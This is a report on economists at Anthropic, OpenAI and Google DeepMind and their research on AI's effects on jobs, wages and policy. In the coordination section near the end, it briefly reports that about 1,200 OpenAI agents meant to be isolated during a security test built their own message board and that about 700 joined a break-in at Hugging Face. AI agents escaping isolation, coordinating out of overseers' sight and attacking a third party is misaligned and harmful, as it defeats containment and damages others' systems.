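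Other objections are still open. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what is already visible. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The team agreed that many of these were real limitations and said it planned to address many of them in later versions.

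The objection about technological progress may be the most serious. In the model, AI's help with research adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical work such as running experiments limits its effect. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably too low. They also leave out advanced robots and the possibility that people who lose their jobs will spend less, causing further job losses.

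Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults. Feeding their typical answers into the model produces a result close to the substantial scenario. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI was improving and spreading (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

### Dario Amodei's warnings

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has been much gloomier than its economists. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, traces his changing position. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people might simply do far more of the remaining 10%. The next month he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property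 of the technology".

Only the extreme scenario of the three reaches Amodei's range, with 11.9% unemployment at the start of 2030. In the substantial scenario, unemployment reaches only 4.6%, even though the economy grows by 5.4% a year, somewhat faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom. Amodei's public warning was therefore close to the worst case that Anthropic's economists later modeled.

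So far, however, McCrory's evidence counts only against the early end of Amodei's forecast. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and McCrory expected no noticeable rise from AI over the following year. But the three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, and unemployment in 2026 is low in all of them.

McCrory also points out that there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task. But a company can cut staff without automating a whole job. If AI takes over 60% of the work of ten bookkeepers, four people can do the rest, unless cheaper bookkeeping brings in more customers.

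### Can Anthropic steer AI towards helping workers?

In September 2026, McCrory told a forum at Harvard that his team wanted to test whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards augmenting workers rather than replacing them. Economists call this directed technical change. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson. He also wants to help the company see where its commercial decisions conflict with the public benefit.

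The Index offers some evidence that product design affects how much people delegate to Claude. Anthropic found that people give Claude more freedom in Claude Code, its programming tool, than in ordinary chat, mostly because they delegate more when doing the same kinds of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds in chat but a single instruction in Claude Code. The difference remained when both used the same model. Anthropic could presumably design its products to keep people more involved, but customers who want to hand work over might go to a competitor.

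The right target is also hard to identify. The economist Jason Furman, who moderated the forum, asked McCrory how he would classify a model that took over the work of Furman's research assistant. McCrory answered that it would augment Furman and displace the assistant. If Furman worked through his drafts with Claude, the Index would record augmentation even though the assistant would have lost their job.

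## What have the economists at OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced?

OpenAI's economists have mostly measured who uses ChatGPT and what they use it for. Google DeepMind's have mostly written theory and policy papers, and they predict that AI will cut wages before it cuts jobs. Former OpenAI staff have complained about limits on what the company's researchers can publish, but OpenAI denies suppressing research.

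### Ronnie Chatterji and the team he took over

OpenAI appointed Chatterji, a professor of business and public policy at Duke, on 22 October 2024. It asked him to study growth, job creation, long-term trends in the labour market and how workers could benefit from AI. He had unusually long experience in government for an academic. Under Joe Biden he oversaw the $52 billion CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. He had also been acting deputy director of the White House National Economic Council and chief economist of the Commerce Department, and had worked for Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers.

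OpenAI already had an economic research team, led by Pamela Mishkin. The team had recently been part of AGI Readiness, a group that studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the group, announced his departure the day after Chatterji's appointment. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that OpenAI was disbanding AGI Readiness and moving its economists under Chatterji.

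### What OpenAI's economists have measured

The team published its first note on productivity on 22 July 2025. When announcing it, OpenAI (2025) cited reports that ChatGPT had saved teachers nearly six hours a week and Pennsylvania state employees an average of 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. If the state employees filled that time with equally useful work, they would get about 25% more done.

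But reported time savings are weak evidence of higher productivity. People have to guess how long a task would have taken without ChatGPT, and they may forget the time they spent fixing its mistakes. In some of the controlled trials that Anthropic's economists reviewed, AI slowed people down. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show whether Pennsylvania's residents got better services.

The team's most useful work is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues. They used an automated system to classify more than a million conversations from consumer accounts, so that no researcher had to read them. By mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Work use also grew, but more slowly. The study left out business accounts, so it understates the share of ChatGPT use that is for work.

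These results help explain why AI's benefits are hard to see in economic statistics. Chatterji told an audience at Columbia Business School that people mainly use ChatGPT for practical guidance, writing and finding information, little of which shows up in GDP. For example, someone who fixes a leaking tap with ChatGPT's help instead of paying a plumber is better off, but GDP is slightly lower.

In February 2026 OpenAI began publishing its usage data under the name Signals, its counterpart to the Anthropic Economic Index. In the first report, OpenAI (2026) argued that people were adopting AI faster than official statistics could track. The data, which anyone can download, break down consumer use by country and by whether it is for work, and business use by industry and department. The news aggregator NeuronFeed reported faster growth in early 2026 among people over 35 and people with typically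 feminine names. It also reported that the heaviest business users were pulling ahead of other firms.

The essays in OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, a series that began in August 2026, present their authors' own views on the future economy, not the research team's findings. They include "The eternal complement" and "The future of the firm".

### Outside economists at OpenAI

OpenAI works with outside economists on particular projects and has not announced a standing council like Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In July 2025 it announced a 12-month collaboration between Chatterji, Jason Furman of Harvard and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Furman had chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, so he and Strain could speak to both parties. They were to write a research agenda and develop ways to measure AI's effect on jobs, working from OpenAI's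 new centre in Washington.

The 12 months ended in July 2026 with little public output. OpenAI's *Research and analysis* page describes country reports, studies of ChatGPT use, and briefings on business adoption and productivity, but it doesn't mention an agenda or any measures from the three economists.

A newer programme, the Economic Research Exchange, could be more valuable. OpenAI (2026) launched it in June to let selected outside researchers use its tools and data for their own projects, and named the first group in August. An economist could, for example, study whether firms that adopt ChatGPT hire fewer graduates. OpenAI promises "credible, independent evidence", but it chooses the projects and puts them through a review. It doesn't say in the launch announcement whether it can delay or block a paper. A review limited to protecting users' privacy would be reasonable, but the evidence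 wouldn't be independent if the review also covered the conclusions.

### Exposure, replacement and young workers

Chatterji argued at the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, Portugal, that a task's exposure to AI doesn't mean AI will replace the worker. His main example, as 杨 reported in *AI会带来失业？*, was his father, also an economist. His father had been running his calculations on a mainframe with punch cards, and his job looked very exposed when he brought a personal computer into the office in 1985. But the computer let him do the calculations at his desk, and he became more productive. Chatterji added that software jobs had not declined, though many people had predicted they would.

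He is right about what exposure means, but his father already had a job. The story leaves out the young people who might have been hired to prepare the punch cards. A company can keep all its experienced programmers, give them AI and stop recruiting graduates.

Recent evidence suggests that something like this may be happening. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of Google DeepMind's research, reports that entry-level employment in affected occupations fell by 7.7% to 19%. Employment and pay for senior staff held steady or rose. The entry-level drop is consistent with Anthropic's weaker evidence on hiring of young people, though other causes, such as higher interest rates, could explain part of it. Still, Chatterji's argument is much more reassuring for mid-career workers than for people looking for a first job.

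### Did OpenAI's research turn into advocacy?

Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). The account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources who spoke to WIRED. They also said at least one other team member had left. Some believed OpenAI had become wary of publishing work on job losses and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

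OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it is "expected to take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. That could mean publishing bad news along with a plan to deal with it, or withholding the news until there is a plan.

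Cunningham now measures AI capabilities at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. His biography there mentions the ChatGPT study but not the dispute.

Brundage's complaint is milder, but he made it publicly and under his own name. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile that he found it hard to publish on all the topics important to him. He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but "the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. OpenAI offered to fund his later work, but he hesitated because accepting could compromise his independence. He published the post the week Chatterji was appointed, so it isn't evidence about how Chatterji has run the team.

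OpenAI's publications give the advocacy complaint some support. The company describes its economic research in terms of adoption, use and productivity, with no category for job losses. It also put the 2025 productivity announcement and the first Signals report under the heading "Global Affairs". According to Meyer, the vice-president for global affairs in 2024 was Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. But OpenAI also publicized the finding that most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, which a pure advocacy team would have been unlikely to do. It seems likely that the economists can publish honest measurements but find it harder to publish bad news about jobs.

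### Google DeepMind's policy scores

Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics and a professor at the University of Chicago, wrote on Substack that he joined DeepMind to build a research programme on the economics of AGI. The group publishes essays through the DeepMind Institute, which describes them in a disclaimer as "conversation starters" rather than Google's official view.

In an essay on how governments should respond to AGI, Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluated eleven policies by four standards:

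- whether they give people more control over their lives and strengthen democracy
- how well they protect living standards
- whether they would work in many different futures
- how feasible they are.

A research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated system of AI agents to assess 24 policies on work, welfare and tax in scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

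A negative income tax pays money to people whose earnings are low. Suppose the government guarantees everyone $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents of it for every dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 would receive another $7,000, and the payments would stop once earnings reached $24,000.

The scheme suits a least-regret strategy because the payments adjust automatically. It stays fairly cheap if AI eliminates few jobs, because few people qualify, and it starts paying out without a new law if AI eliminates millions. Retraining, by contrast, is little use if there are no jobs to retrain for, and an equal payment to everyone is very expensive if most people still have good jobs.

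The main weakness of the negative income tax is its funding, since payments would rise just as revenue from income tax on wages fell. The automated scoring is also a weak reason to prefer the policy. AI models learn from what economists have written, and many economists have liked the negative income tax since Milton Friedman promoted it in the 1960s, so a high score may partly reflect its popularity in the literature. Comparing the automated scores with scores from human experts would help settle this.

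### Why coordination between AI agents matters

The group's most ambitious work is an essay, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), published in *The Economics of Intelligence* on 29 October with a technical paper. Imas, Koh and Legg try to explain why AI models can beat most people on many tests while the economy looks much the same. They argue that companies compete as teams, and AI agents are still bad at working in teams. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, so this is hardly a fringe view within the company.

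Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) illustrate this in their technical paper, *Organizing Intelligence*, with an imaginary economy of 14 people. Six are coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six are writers with the opposite scores. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 for both but help other people work together.

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its team's average scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A team of coders averages 9 in coding and 1 in writing, so its competence is only 1.8, while an equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 in both and has a competence of 5. In a six-person firm, switching from all coders to the equal mix raises output per person from 5.0 to 13.8 without anyone getting better at their job. Copies of one AI model can't gain in this way because they all have the same weaknesses.

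The size of this advantage depends on how uneven people's skills are. If the coders scored 5 for writing and the writers 5 for coding, a team of only coders or only writers would already have a competence of 6.4, and mixing them would raise it only to 7. The evidence for this unevenness comes from tests of 100 people in six subjects. According to 新智元, a person's score in one subject barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. This is surprising because people who score well on one mental test usually score well on others. The result needs repeating with a larger group.

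Each worker and each AI also has a coordination score, which determines how big a firm can usefully grow. Larger firms can divide up the work more finely, but their members spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand work over. With the paper's numbers, the size at which output per worker peaks is:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination score) − 1

A score of 0.75 gives a best firm size of six, 0.9 gives about 17, and 0.99 gives 174. At 1 or above, there is no limit, and each addition to the firm makes everyone in it more productive. One giant AI firm then takes over if the market is large enough. Better coding or writing makes every firm more productive but doesn't change its best size, so the paper recommends that researchers track coordination more closely.

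Current AI agents appear well below that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which teams of agents failed 41% to 87% of their tasks, and in which adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. According to 新智元, doubling the number of agents in a team raises its output by only about 40% to 60%.

They also count the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a failure of coordination. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated built their own message board during a security test, and about 700 of them joined a break-in. The agents failed to do their assigned work, but a joint attack by about 700 agents also suggests that they can coordinate better than the benchmark results imply.

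### Why wages might fall before jobs disappear

Next, Imas and colleagues add to their imaginary economy an AI that only matches the average person. Each copy costs 1 unit of money to run. By the paper's formula, a firm of seven copies makes about 4.9 units of goods per copy, so each unit costs about 0.20 to make. AI firms multiply until the price falls to that cost, about a third below the 0.30 that the goods sold for before AI.

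Human teams are still more productive, but they must now sell at the lower price. Coders' and writers' pay falls by 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' pay falls by 46%. Nobody stops working, because the alternative outside these firms is worth only 0.25. A government that tracked only employment would therefore miss the fall in pay.

If AI then becomes better than every human at both coding and writing but no better at coordinating, specialists' pay falls to 0.39. Coordinators, who score lowest on any individual test, earn more (0.48) because they can help the AI agents work together. Once AI passes the coordination threshold, they lose this advantage and some lose their jobs.

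The prediction that wages fall first depends heavily on workers having poor alternatives and accepting large pay cuts. When Imas and colleagues raise the value of workers' alternative from 0.25 to 1, jobs can disappear suddenly. In one example, all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once when AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85 and AI firms become cheaper than human ones. Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 is similarly sensitive to how quickly pay adjusts.

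Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff by 30%, and minimum wages and contracts often prevent it. The early figures for young workers don't fit the prediction well either. 新智元 reports a 4.2% fall in starting pay in affected occupations, which is smaller than any of the falls it reports in entry-level employment. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios "are not empirical forecasts". For people entering the labour market, employment may well fall before pay does.
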